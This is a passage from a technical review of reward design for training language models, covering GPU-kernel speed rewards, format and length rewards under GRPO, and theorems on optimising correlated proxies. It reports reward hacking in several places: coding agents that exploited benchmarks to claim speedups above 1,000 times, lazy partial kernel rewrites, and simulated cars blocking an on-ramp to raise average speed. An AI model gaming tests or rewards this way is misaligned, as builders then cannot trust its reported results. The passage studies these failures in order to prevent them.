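The lazy program still gets an average reward of about 1.9. The rewrite that is 1.5 times as fast now gets 1 + 1.5 + 0.86 = 3.36 when it works, if its kernels account for 86% of the time. Its average reward is therefore higher than the lazy program's if it works more than 57% of the time, down from 76%. For a rewrite that is 1.2 times as fast, the required success rate falls from 86% to 62%.

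Liu and colleagues argue that speed still matters most in this reward, because PR can't exceed 1. This is only partly right. Let the reference take 1 unit of time, let g be the time spent in the model's kernels, and let o be the time spent in operations left to PyTorch. The speedup is 1/(o + g) and PR is g/(o + g), so below the cap on speedup a correct program earns

R = 1 + (1 + g)/(o + g).

When o is below 1, the reward falls as g rises, so a model can't raise it by slowing down its own kernels to increase their share. But the reward also stays above 2, the lazy program's score, however slow the program is. For example, a correct program that replaces every operation and takes twice as long as the reference scores 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. This may let a model practise full rewrites before it can make them fast, but it also means the reward is partly for coverage rather than speed.

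The group also filtered the training samples by PR. It dropped samples with a PR below 0.3, kept all those above 0.4, and kept those in between with a probability that rose steadily from 0 to 1. Training therefore stopped reinforcing most lazy programs. A sharp cut-off at 0.3 worked less well than the gradual one, but better than using neither the new reward nor the filter.

### Results against ordinary and compiled PyTorch

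With both changes, Fast@1.2 rose well above its earlier ceiling. The table shows Level 2 results as percentages of all programs. "Compiled" means the reference was compiled with torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically.

| Model | Fast@1 | Fast@1.2 | Fast@1.5 | Fast@1, compiled | Fast@1.2, compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 30.6 | 9.2 | 2.6 | Not given | Not given |
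| 8-billion model before reinforcement learning | 8.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 | Not given | Not given |
| Dr. Kernel, 8 billion | 46.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| Dr. Kernel, 14 billion | 49.2 | 25.6 | 7.4 | 23.5 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 9.2 | 20.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.7 | 28.6 | 13.1 | 22.1 | 3.6 |

The larger model came close to two much bigger commercial models of the time. Lazy optimisation had become less common but still occurred. Reinforcement learning multiplied the smaller model's Fast@1 by 5.2 and its Fast@1.2 by 3.6. Among its programs that were at least as fast as the reference, the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast therefore fell from 64% to 43%. Part of that fall may be harmless, since the successes before reinforcement learning were probably on the easiest problems.

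The 14-billion-parameter model could also write faster programs than it usually did. When Liu and colleagues gave it more turns, 31.6% of its final programs were at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference. The figure was 47.8% when they took the best program from all the turns instead of the final one.

Almost all the larger speedups disappeared when the programs were compared with the compiled reference. The 14-billion-parameter model's Fast@1.2 fell from 25.6% to 1.9%, and none of its Level 2 programs was 1.5 times as fast as the reference. The commercial models also fell to between 3% and 4%. Much of what the models had learned was probably fusion that the compiler does anyway. Anyone can turn on the compiler, so for most builders speed over ordinary PyTorch is an easily improved proxy.

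Newer models have the same difficulty with stricter baselines. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with tighter correctness checks and a reference that used TF32, a faster but less precise number format. None of the models averaged a speedup above 1 at any level. GPT-5.5's overall average fell from 1.43 under the standard test to 0.88. The benchmark also measured memory, which most kernel rewards leave out, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory at peak than PyTorch.

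### How this differs from reward hacking

Better checks can catch a reward-hacking program, which gets a high speed measurement without doing the work that the test is meant to time. A lazy program passes these checks because it does the required computation and its measured time is accurate.

In *Dr. Kernel*, training stalled after about 50 steps without a check for hacking. With the check, the larger model's share of hacked answers fell from about 20% to 3% during training. But the run in which Fast@1.2 flattened already had the check, so something other than hacking limited it.

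In *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025), a model fused only the simple operations and left the convolution to PyTorch. The researchers classed this as reward hacking and gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations. That rules out most programs that optimize only the easy parts, but it also forces the model to replace library code that it may not be able to outperform.

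They also observed that hacking tends to appear when tasks exceed a model's ability. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often failed to write any correct kernel, so its hacked answers were probably the only ones with a positive reward. GRPO then amplifies those answers. If 15 of 16 answers get a reward of 0 and one gets a positive reward, that answer has an advantage of 3.87, however small its reward. It helped to switch to a 32-billion-parameter model, which could solve more of the problems without hacking. The group did not vary task difficulty to test the idea.

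Later reports suggest that model weakness isn't the only cause. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes capable coding agents that exploited the test and reported speedups of more than 1,000 times. NVIDIA rejected 14.5% of its own agents' submissions when it built a newer benchmark, SOL-ExecBench. Extreme speed targets may be beyond strong models too, but neither report tests this.

### Later training runs

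Most kernel-training results from the rest of 2026 show correctness or small speedups improving more than large speedups. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, a February paper from the company Makora, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5's share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share that beat PyTorch's compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. Among correct kernels, the share that beat the compiler fell from 34% to 28%. The extra correct kernels may have been for harder problems, so this fall doesn't show that the model got worse at making any particular kernel fast.

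*daVinci-kernel* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the profiling reward again in June and added a library of optimisation techniques, which a model writes up from its own successful attempts. A technique enters the library only if the model uses it successfully in a fresh attempt with a speedup of at least 1.2×. During training and testing, the model receives up to three relevant techniques with each problem. The table shows Level 2 results for models with 14 billion parameters, all trained with the profiling reward.

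| Model | Fast@1 | Fast@1.2 | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel, as published | 49.2% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Dr. Kernel, rerun by Fu and colleagues | 58.5% | 18.1% | 31% |
| New system without the library | 65.6% | 22.0% | 34% |
| New system with the library | 70.6% | 27.1% | 38% |

In the rerun, *Dr. Kernel* produced more programs that matched the reference but fewer that clearly beat it, so the profiling reward does not reliably solve the problem. The library helped, most clearly in the 8-billion-parameter model, where it lowered Fast@1 from 51.6% to 44.8% but raised Fast@1.2 from 16.5% to 22.1%. Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone gives breadth but not depth.

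In September, *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported mixed results for AMD's GPUs. When the task was to improve existing kernels, reinforcement learning raised the model's correctness from 70% to 84%, but the average speedup of its ten best programs rose only from 1.06 to 1.14. That rise may partly reflect having more correct programs to choose the best ten from. On another benchmark, TritonBench-G, both correctness and speed improved a lot, with correctness rising from 10.3% to 33.2% and the average speedup of correct programs from 1.19 to 1.46.

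The clearest exception is from March. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, trained a ByteDance model with 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. They replaced the speedup in the reward with milestones:

- −1 for an incorrect program
- 1 for a correct one
- 2 for one more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch
- 3 for one more than 5% faster than both ordinary and compiled PyTorch

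They compared this with a reward equal to the speedup over compiled PyTorch, or −1 for an incorrect program. Apart from its stricter baseline and lack of a cap, the comparison reward is the original *Dr. Kernel* reward minus 1, so it creates the same incentives.

| Reward | Correct | Faster than compiled PyTorch | Average speedup over compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
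| Milestones | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

The model's programs were almost always correct with either reward, but they were almost always faster only with the milestone reward. Dai and colleagues attribute this to raw speedups being noisy and depending heavily on how easy a problem is, so that a few large values can dominate training.

The milestones also make riskier rewrites more worthwhile. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for each group's reward, assuming that a safe rewrite works 95% of the time and only matches the baseline, and that a bold one is 1.5 times as fast. For the milestones, the bold rewrite beats both baselines and the safe one beats neither.

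| Reward | Success rate at which the bold rewrite pays |
|---|---|
| Tehrani and colleagues | 78% |
| *Dr. Kernel*, original | 76% |
| Baronio and colleagues | 69% |
| *Dr. Kernel*, with profiling ratio | 57% |
| Dai and colleagues, milestones | 48% |

Tehrani and colleagues' reward ranks highest because it passes the sum of correctness and speedup through an S-shaped curve. A correct program that only matches the compiler's speed gets 0.55, and one that is 1.5 times as fast gets 0.67. Baronio and colleagues add only 0.3 for correctness to the speedup, which lowers the required rate a little.

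The calculation treats each attempt separately, and it can't explain all the differences between the groups. Dai and colleagues used a far larger model than Liu and Fu. Their agent could also take up to 200 turns per problem, and they counted the fastest correct program it wrote. Their comparison of two rewards for one model is better evidence that the form of the reward matters, although it doesn't show whether less noise or the stronger incentive to take risks made the difference.

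More turns during training also seem to encourage the model to write more ambitious programs. When Baronio and colleagues trained a model with one turn per problem, its reward levelled off after 50 steps because it stuck to safe, correct kernels. With four turns, which let the model repair failed attempts, the reward kept rising. In testing, both versions solved 82% of the problems, but the average speedup was 1.10 for the version trained with four turns and 0.85 for the version trained with one.

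### Search rewards the best attempt

Builders who only need one fast kernel can also avoid the trade-off by sampling many programs, discarding the failures and keeping the fastest. A risky rewrite that works only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Tehrani and colleagues' trained model beat the compiler on 21.8% of problems in a single attempt, but on 72.9% as part of a full coding agent.

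For *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran more than a thousand simultaneous sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 on the SOL-ExecBench problems in November, without training the model. They stored every correct kernel in an archive. On 209 problems, their kernels averaged 4.40 times the speed of an optimised PyTorch baseline. The figures aren't directly comparable with those from the training studies, which used different models, hardware and problems, but they show that large speedups over optimised PyTorch are possible on many problems.

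The archive also let the search pass through slower programs, which a reward based only on each program's own speed would have discouraged. On one problem, the best line of kernels had reached 9.71 times the baseline's speed when an agent replaced a central part with a new design, and speed fell to 1.52 times the baseline. The next agent repaired the design and reached 7.10, and a third combined it with the best kernel found so far and reached 13.97. Descendants of the 1.52 kernel eventually reached 27.36, while the best kernel outside that line reached 24.87. Of the 235 final kernels, 75 had at least one ancestor that was more than 10% slower than the best kernel at the time.

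## Language models rewarded for format and length as well as correct answers

Correctness is the hard part for models that solve mathematics problems, whereas for the models that write GPU programs it is easy and speed is hard. Developers often supplement the reward for correct mathematical answers with easier rewards, usually for putting the answer in a set format or keeping it short, and the model may then improve only on format or length.

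Rewarding format helps an automatic checker find the final answer, which it has to do before it can mark it. A model that puts the right answer in an unexpected place gets no credit. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *COPO* with base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. They gave a reward of 0 if the checker found no answer, 0.1 if it found a wrong one and 1 if it found the right one. The 0.1 lets a model learn to put its answer where the checker can find it, even before it has solved any problems.

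Length rewards exist because long answers take more compute. The length reward in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* is 1 − x², where x rises from 0 at a lower limit on tokens to 1 at an upper limit.

### When a group contains no correct answer

When there are several rewards, standard GRPO adds them up and calculates each answer's advantage from the total. Suppose a model writes four wrong answers to a problem, and three of them earn 1 point for having the right format. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the three formatted answers each get an advantage of 0.58 and the other gets −1.73. These advantages depend only on format, so training makes three wrong answers more likely.

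A smaller format reward doesn't change this. With 0.1 points for format, the totals are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, but the standard deviation also shrinks tenfold, so the advantages stay the same. The Dr. GRPO variant doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it would keep this signal small.

Now suppose that one of the three formatted answers is correct, which earns another point. The size of the format reward now matters:

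| Answer | Advantage with 1 point for format | With 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted | 1.41 | 1.72 |
| Wrong, formatted (two answers) | 0 | −0.50 |
| Wrong, unformatted | −1.41 | −0.72 |

With the smaller reward, wrong answers become less likely even when their format is right. But on hard problems, most groups contain no correct answer. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight answers have no correct one.

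### How spread changes the weights

Let reward k have weight w_k and, within a group, mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k. On its own it would give an answer the advantage A_k = (r_k − μ_k)/σ_k. The total reward r differs from its mean μ by the sum of the parts' differences:

r − μ = Σ w_k(r_k − μ_k) = Σ w_k σ_k A_k.

Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the total, gives the GRPO advantage:

A = Σ (w_k σ_k / σ) A_k.

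Each reward's influence therefore depends on its spread as well as on the weight that builders chose. For a reward of 0 or 1 with success rate p, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.14 when p is 2%. If half the answers have the right format and 2% are correct, format has about 3.6 times as much influence as correctness, even with equal weights.

A reward that is the same for every answer drops out of the advantages. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) proved this in *Goldilocks RL* for a right-or-wrong reward combined with another that has settled at a constant value. Once every answer has the right format, the advantages are the same as they would be without a format reward.

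The problem therefore arises while a few answers still have the wrong format. Suppose 95% of answers have the right format and 5% are correct, independently of each other. In 44% of groups of eight, the answers don't differ on either reward, so there is no training signal. In 40% of the remaining groups, the answers differ only in format. GRPO scales the advantages in these groups to the same spread as in groups that contain a correct answer, even though the model has little left to learn about format.

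Length is worse in this respect, because two answers rarely have the same number of tokens. Take four wrong answers of 200, 220, 240 and 260 tokens, with a length reward that falls from 1 at 0 tokens to 0 at 4,000. Their rewards average 0.997 and are all within 0.002 of each other, but their advantages range from 1.30 for the shortest answer to −1.38 for the longest. Setting a length below which every answer gets the full reward avoids this.

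Han and colleagues argue that a model learns the easy format reward first, and that the rewards in each group then become alike and learning stops. They didn't measure this, but the formula supports it if the model still can't solve the problems after it has learned the format.

### Experiments with format rewards

In a small open testbed, a model with 500 million parameters trained on 100 school mathematics problems. A reward for format alone raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 0.438 to 1.000 but cut accuracy from 0.228 to 0.025. Accuracy had already fallen to 0.060 after 20 steps.

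A reward weighted 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format raised accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325 and the format score from 0.390 to 0.838. A reward for accuracy alone raised accuracy to 0.335, but the format score fell to 0.062. Adding the format reward therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, though these results come from single runs with small test sets.

A reward for format alone can improve results. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), it improved mathematics results as quickly as a correctness reward for about the first 15 steps, then had almost no effect over the rest of a run of more than 100 steps. In *MindCube* (2025), which trained a model to reason about space from a few images, the format reward raised accuracy from 40.57% to 45.05%. Rewarding only correct answers gave 50.76%, and adding a small format reward gave 49.52%.

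The difference may depend on why the model was failing. A model that can solve a problem but puts the answer where the checker can't find it will have higher measured accuracy as soon as it learns the format. But a format reward may teach a model to skip the work if it can produce the format without working through the problem. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, found that a moderate format reward can help a lot. Their 7-billion-parameter model reads a description of a planning problem, such as how much stock to order each week, and writes a program to solve it. It solved 34.1% of problems before reinforcement learning, 41.7% after training without a format reward and 48.5% after training with a format weight of 0.5. A smaller format weight did better still.

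*HiPRAG* (2025) also found that too much weight on format lowers accuracy. For a model that answers questions using a search tool, accuracy fell from 64.1% at a format weight of 0.2 to 63.2% at 0.4 and 61.2% at 0.6. These runs used PPO, which doesn't compare answers within a group, so the GRPO formula can't explain the decline.

*ToolRL* (2025), a study of models that call outside tools, likewise concluded that correctness should count more than format. It also tested a schedule that starts with both rewards on the same scale and gradually reduces the one for format.

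### Correct answers with a negative advantage

The easy rewards can even make a correct answer less likely. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDEPO* that this happens whenever a correct answer's total reward is below the group's mean. They train models to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A proof earns 1 point if it is correct and −1 if it isn't, plus between −1 and 1 for brevity and between −1 and 1 for avoiding repetition.

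Suppose a correct proof is long and repetitive, so its reward is 1 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.4. Three wrong attempts are short and varied, and each gets a reward of −1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.7. The correct proof then has an advantage of −1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of 0.58.

The paper argues that a correct answer can get a negative advantage only if the correct answers have a lower average reward than the whole group. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. If two correct answers have total rewards of 1.9 and 1.0 and two wrong ones have 0.9 each, the group's mean is 1.175. The correct answer with 1.0 then gets a negative advantage, even though the correct answers average 1.45.

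This second case may be what builders want, since a length reward is supposed to favour the shorter of two correct answers. In the proof example, however, wrong answers score higher than a correct one. Builders can prevent that by making the reward gap between right and wrong answers larger than the combined range of the other rewards. Here the gap is 2 points and the combined range is 4.

To remedy this, Yan and colleagues let correctness alone decide the sign of the advantage on problems the model usually fails. Correct proofs get an advantage between 0 and 1, wrong ones get an advantage between −1 and 0, and the other rewards determine where in that range each falls. Once the model solves a problem often enough, training on that problem returns to the ordinary GRPO calculation. The table shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters.

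| Training | MiniF2F pass rate | MathOlympiadBench problems solved | PutnamBench problems solved | Average tokens on PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 60 | 25 | Not given |
| GRPO, correctness only | 84.8% | 61 | 27 | 30,148 |
| GRPO, all three rewards | 83.2% | 59 | 24 | 26,216 |
| Sign set by correctness, all three rewards | 85.3% | 62 | 31 | 28,510 |

Ordinary GRPO with all three rewards produced shorter answers but solved fewer problems than the untrained model. The new rule did better on all three benchmarks and still shortened the answers somewhat. Part of its advantage may come from its training data, in which 30% of the problems were especially hard, compared with 20% for the two GRPO versions. Yan and colleagues chose the share that worked best for each method.

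### Normalising each reward separately

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (August 2026) reports a more severe failure with a length reward. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on mathematics problems received the full length reward for answers up to 1,024 tokens and none for answers of 2,048 tokens or more. Plain GRPO raised the average length reward from 0.419 to 0.973, but correctness fell from 0.327 to 0.296.

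The paper compares two remedies. The first is an existing method called GDPO, which works in three steps:

1. Standardise each reward separately within the group, which gives the advantages A_k.
2. Add them up using the chosen weights.
3. Standardise the results across the whole batch of problems.

GDPO stops a reward with a large spread from dominating the others. It can also give different advantages to answers whose rewards add up to the same total.

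However, GDPO also enlarges tiny differences in a nearly saturated reward. The second remedy, the paper's own SA-MRPO, addresses this by changing the weights in step 2. It calculates each reward's saturation s_k, its average over the batch as a share of its possible range, and multiplies that reward's weight by (1 − s_k)^γ. Setting γ to 0 gives GDPO, and higher values reduce the weight of nearly saturated rewards more sharply.

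With γ = 0.75 and 95% of answers in the right format, the format reward keeps 11% of its weight. The last step standardises across the batch, not within each group as in GRPO, so a group whose answers differ only in format now has a weak signal.

The next table uses the same four answers of 200 to 260 tokens, except that the longest is now correct. It assumes equal weights, γ = 0.75 and batch averages equal to those of this group. The GDPO and SA-MRPO figures are from before the final step, which doesn't change their signs.

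| Answer | GRPO | GDPO | SA-MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 260 tokens | 1.73 | 0.35 | 1.38 |
| Wrong, 240 tokens | −0.58 | −0.99 | −0.47 |
| Wrong, 220 tokens | −0.58 | −0.09 | −0.46 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.58 | 0.72 | −0.45 |

In this group, GDPO ranks the shortest wrong answer above the correct one because of a 60-token difference in length. GRPO ranks the correct answer higher because the length rewards vary very little compared with the correctness rewards. Normalising the rewards separately is therefore not always an improvement.

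The paper gives the exact value of γ at which an answer's advantage changes sign. Suppose an answer does well on a reward with a remaining share b₁ = 1 − s₁ and badly on one with a larger remaining share b₂. If its weighted advantage on the first is χ times the size of its disadvantage on the second, with χ above 1, the sign changes at

γ* = ln χ / ln(b₂/b₁).

For the 200-token answer, χ is 2.25 and b₂/b₁ is about 225, so any γ above 0.15 makes its advantage negative.

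### A theorem on decomposed rewards

Separate treatment can also go further, with builders optimising each reward on its own instead of the total. Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, present a Reward Decomposition Theorem that bounds how much worse this can be. The loss is negligible, they argue, if the rewards are well aligned, meaning that answers which score high on one tend to score high on the others. They measure alignment as

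α = Σ w_j w_k Cov(r_j, r_k) / Var(r),

where the sum covers each pair of rewards once.

The paper describes α as ranging from −1 to 1, with separate optimisation nearly as good as joint optimisation when α is close to 1. But the variance in the denominator includes every covariance twice, so α is always below 1/2, and with two rewards it can't exceed 1/4. The general idea is still plausible, but builders can't test for it by looking for a value near 1.

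Adams and colleagues also prove that GRPO with several rewards converges to a stationary point, where the average gradient is zero. Convergence is slower with more rewards and faster with larger groups, though both effects follow from their assumption about how noise grows with the number of rewards. Convergence doesn't mean that the model has learned the task. If every answer has the right format but none is correct, all the advantages are zero, so this is also a stationary point, ignoring any penalty for drift.

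### What the remedies gain and cost

The next table gives average rewards for the 7-billion-parameter model, from three training runs per method. SAW is another method that adjusts the weights during training based on how much each reward varies. The sum column adds the two rewards with equal weight.

| Method | Correctness | Length reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.327 | 0.419 | 0.746 |
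| GRPO | 0.296 | 0.973 | 1.269 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 1.445 |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 | 1.437 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 | 1.456 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 | 1.439 |

The sum rose by 70% under GRPO, even though the model solved fewer problems. The sum was also slightly higher for GDPO than for SA-MRPO with γ = 1, even though SA-MRPO's correctness score was 9 percentage points higher. These differences in correctness would be visible during training only if correctness and length were plotted separately. The GRPO run also included a format reward and a penalty for drift, so its poor result can't be attributed entirely to how it combined the rewards.

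SA-MRPO's gain in correctness came with longer answers. On four mathematics benchmarks, SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75 averaged 856 tokens per answer, compared with 487 for GDPO. GDPO's answers averaged less than half the maximum length that earned the full reward for length, which suggests that it kept shortening them after there was little left to gain.

The gains also look smaller on those benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 47.8% accuracy and used 2,212 tokens per answer. GRPO lowered accuracy to 33.2%, GDPO to 42.6% and SAW to 47.4%, while SA-MRPO raised it to 49.9%. SA-MRPO gained on three of the four benchmarks, but its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 50.0% before training to 28.3%. AIME problems may need longer reasoning than the length reward allowed, in which case changing the weights can only partly help.

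SA-MRPO also did better than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on other mathematics models and reward combinations, with one training run each. It went over the token budget more often in 10 of the 15, but never in more than 1.7% of answers. In programming, where the easy reward was for code that runs without errors, SA-MRPO's programs passed more tests than GDPO's on three of four benchmarks, but they had errors more often on three of the four and equally often on the other.

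Errors in the length reward could in theory undermine SA-MRPO. If a faulty checker sets 30% of length rewards to zero, their average can't rise above 0.7, however short the answers are, so with γ = 0.75 the length reward always keeps at least 41% of its weight. But in a test with this much noise, SA-MRPO lost 2.1 percentage points of correctness, while GDPO lost 5.9 and DVAO, a method that also uses the spread of each reward, lost 10.2. Training without noise had gained about 10 to 12 points, so DVAO lost nearly all of its gain. With 10% noise, no method lost more than 0.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run.

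GDPO also didn't work in small-scale runs with a search agent, according to *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026). Training on a simple sum of rewards collapsed too, and Verma's remedy was to make the other rewards depend on correctness. Training on answer quality alone collapsed in a setting where training on several rewards did not, so dropping the other rewards wasn't a solution.

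## When improving the proxy improves the target: formal results

Experiments can show that a proxy worked for one system, but builders want to know in advance whether it will work for theirs. Several theorems partly answer this. The oldest restricts only the form of the reward that builders add. Later ones assume a known correlation between proxy and target, or a particular way of training.

### Adding a reward without changing the best policy

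Suppose an agent gets 1 point for reaching the end of a maze and nothing before that. Builders may add a reward for progress so that it gets feedback sooner. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. The builders give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and each time the agent moves from s to s′ they add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which each later reward counts for less. This method is potential-based shaping.

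Over an episode, the added terms cancel because the agent gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the added rewards total −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. That total is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned points for moving closer to its goal and learned to circle the goal indefinitely. If each metre closer earns 1 point and moving away carries no penalty, a loop that goes 3 metres in and 3 metres out earns 3 points. If the reward is instead the change in a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, with γ = 1, the agent loses 3 points on the way out and the loop earns nothing.

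The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. In a maze, a potential based on straight-line distance rewards the agent for entering a dead end near the goal and penalizes it for leaving, so the agent may take longer to find the route than it would without shaping. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, note more generally that changing the reward can slow training even if it preserves the ranking of policies. In the robot-arm test by Lee and colleagues, potential-based shaping scored 0.

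Shaping with γ = 1 has no effect on a language model trained with GRPO on whole answers. Every answer to a prompt has the same starting state, so shaping adds the same total reward to each, and GRPO cancels this addition when it subtracts the group's mean.

Developers can check the theorem's conditions by reading their reward code. The usual mistake is to stop an episode at a time limit without setting the final potential to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in some environment. Format bonuses and energy penalties generally aren't potential-based, so they need some other justification.

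### Proxies that correlate with the target

Shaping adds to the target reward, but builders often have to replace that reward entirely. One could call a proxy safe to optimise if it never ranks the worse of two policies higher. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition and concludes that essentially only a rescaled copy of the target qualifies.

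Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy have a positive correlation r with the target over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The reference policy could be ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a lower target reward than the reference policy.

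One of their tests is the traffic task in which self-driving cars learn to block an on-ramp. The proxy is average speed, and the target is a short total commute. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

| Traffic | Share of time under reference policy | Proxy reward | Target reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 49.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 49.99% | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp blocked | 0.02% | 2 | −10 |

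The correlation is 0.95 because blocked ramps are too rare to affect it much. But the policy with the highest proxy reward always blocks the ramp.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how the target can change. Let G_P and G_T be a new policy's gains over the reference policy on the proxy and the target, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

G_T ≥ (G_P − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

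The distance χ² compares the share of time the two policies spend on each state and action. It is the average of (new share / old share − 1)², weighted by the old shares. A policy that always produces fast traffic roughly doubles the share of fast traffic and reduces the other shares to zero, so χ² is about 1. Its proxy gain is also about 1, and the formula guarantees a target gain of at least 0.71. A policy that always blocks the ramp makes blocking, which was rare under the old policy, 5,000 times as common, so χ² is 4,999. Its proxy gain is 3, but the formula allows a target loss of up to 21.1.

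At a given distance, the proxy gain G_P is at most √χ². The guarantee is positive only if G_P is more than √(1 − r²) times that maximum. This threshold is 60% of the maximum for a correlation of 0.8 and 95% for 0.3, so a weakly correlated proxy gives almost no guarantee.

The theorem suggests training to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The table shows the target reward (higher is better) for four simulated tasks: directing self-driving cars, setting pandemic lockdown rules, dosing insulin, and watering tomatoes in a grid world.

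| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, usual KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Target reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

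The usual penalty compares the actions the two policies would choose in the same state. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change by this measure, but it can gradually move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states detects this drift.

For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, so only the choice between χ² and KL matters. The target score rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with the χ² penalty and to 16.81 with the KL penalty, but the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs. In theory, χ² should be safer because it penalises very unusual answers much more heavily than KL does. The scaling laws for reward models use KL, so their distances aren't interchangeable with χ² distances.

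The penalty can block progress even when some policy would improve both the proxy and target rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed problems where this happens because no policy is guaranteed to improve the target. They also chose each penalty's strength by measuring results on the target, which builders may not be able to do for every candidate strength.

### Training for the worst possible target

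A correlation of r leaves many possible targets. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true one is whichever would be worst for the policy. They solved for this worst case exactly:

G_T ≥ r·G_P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G_P²).

For a given r, this limit is never lower than the one from Laidlaw and colleagues. In the traffic example the difference matters most for the good policy:

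| Policy | Proxy gain | Earlier limit on target gain | Worst-case limit | Actual target gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Always blocking | 3.0 | −21.1 | −20.1 | −20.1 |

The new method trains the policy to maximise the worst-case limit and gives the network that estimates χ² more training. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method trained this network too little, so its policies still visited some situations the reference policy never visits. In those situations, the correlation gives no information about the target, so the possible loss is unlimited.

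The robust policies had better worst-case scores, as intended, but not consistently better target rewards. In the pandemic task, the robust policy scored −11.01, compared with −12.84 for the earlier method and −12.01 for the reference policy. The earlier method did better on traffic (−666 against −750), tomatoes (9.10 against 8.24) and chatbot answers (16.51 against 16.32), but its settings were chosen using the true reward, which gave it an advantage.

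The worst-case scores were also too low for the theorem to guarantee more target reward than the reference policy earns. The reference policy scores 0 on this measure by definition, but the chosen robust policies scored about −1.4 on tomatoes, −1.7 on insulin, −63 on the pandemic and −268 on traffic. An ideal optimiser would have kept the reference policy rather than accept a negative score. The robust policies did still earn more target reward than the reference policy.

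The method depends on the correlation r, which builders have to estimate by measuring both rewards on samples from the reference policy. If 100 independent samples give a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end to be cautious. But in the traffic example, a sample of 100 has a 98% chance of containing no blocked ramp, in which case the estimated correlation would be 1 and the penalty would drop to zero. Builders can measure the correlation in common situations this way, but they have to look for rare, harmful ones separately.

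Setting r very low isn't a reliable remedy either. In the insulin task, robust policies trained with r at 0.6 or below did worse on the target than the reference policy. A lower r should have made training more cautious, so these failures probably come from errors in estimating χ² or in optimising the policy.

When the target is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration, a variant of the method finds the weights under which the policy does worst. Builders can use these weights to see which features the policy handles badly. The variant's advantage shrank when the target included features it hadn't trained on.

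### Imitating successful attempts

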